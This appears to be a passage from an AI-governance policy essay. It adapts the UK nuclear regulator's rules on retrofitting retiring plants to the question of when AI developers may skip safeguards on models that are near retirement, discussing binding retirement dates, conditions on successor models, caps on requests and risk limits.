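A developer that is about to retire a model could leave out the £6 million safeguard if it made a binding commitment to retire the model in two months. An announcement would not be enough, because developers have reversed retirements before and can restart a model from its saved weights. A regulator would have to enforce the date and forbid the developer from restarting the model without the safeguard.

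The exemption would also need a condition on the successor model. Otherwise the developer could retire one unprotected model, release another and ask for a new exemption. If the safeguard can carry over to the successor, the regulator could require it from the day of release. No developer could offer a binding end date for an open-weight model.

The EU limited how many hours its exempt power stations could run. A regulator could similarly cap the number of requests to a retiring model or close it to new customers. This would reduce harm that comes from many small misuses, such as fraud, but would do little to prevent harm from a single successful request for help with a weapon.

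A regulator could copy ONR's idea and assume a minimum remaining life for models without a binding retirement date. Twelve months would be a reasonable starting point, because it is near the short end of the usual API lifetimes. In the example, the limit for a safeguard that works for the full twelve months would be £24 million, so the developer would have to build it. A developer that intended to retire the model sooner could avoid the assumption by accepting a binding date. Twelve months would be too long for some preview models, so a regulator might set a shorter minimum for them.

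The easiest rule to adopt may be to keep a list of refused safeguards and reconsider them for the next model. ONR already expects very strong arguments for leaving earlier recommendations unfinished at a nuclear plant's periodic review. An AI developer could record each safeguard it refused because a model was near retirement, then reassess it using the successor's full expected life. This would cover rejected safeguards, which ONR's rule may miss, as well as unfinished ones. Developers could explain their decisions in the safety documents they already publish with many new models.

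A yearly risk limit would be the hardest part of the argument to apply to AI. ONR accepts a short remaining life as a reason not to retrofit only if the risk stays below the Basic Safety Levels, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for how well it had set its risk tolerance, and called its acceptance criteria "vague and discretionary". A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to measure how much risk remains afterwards. Without a limit on that remaining risk, a developer could cite a retirement date two months away to justify not adding safeguards to a model that is too dangerous to run even for that long.
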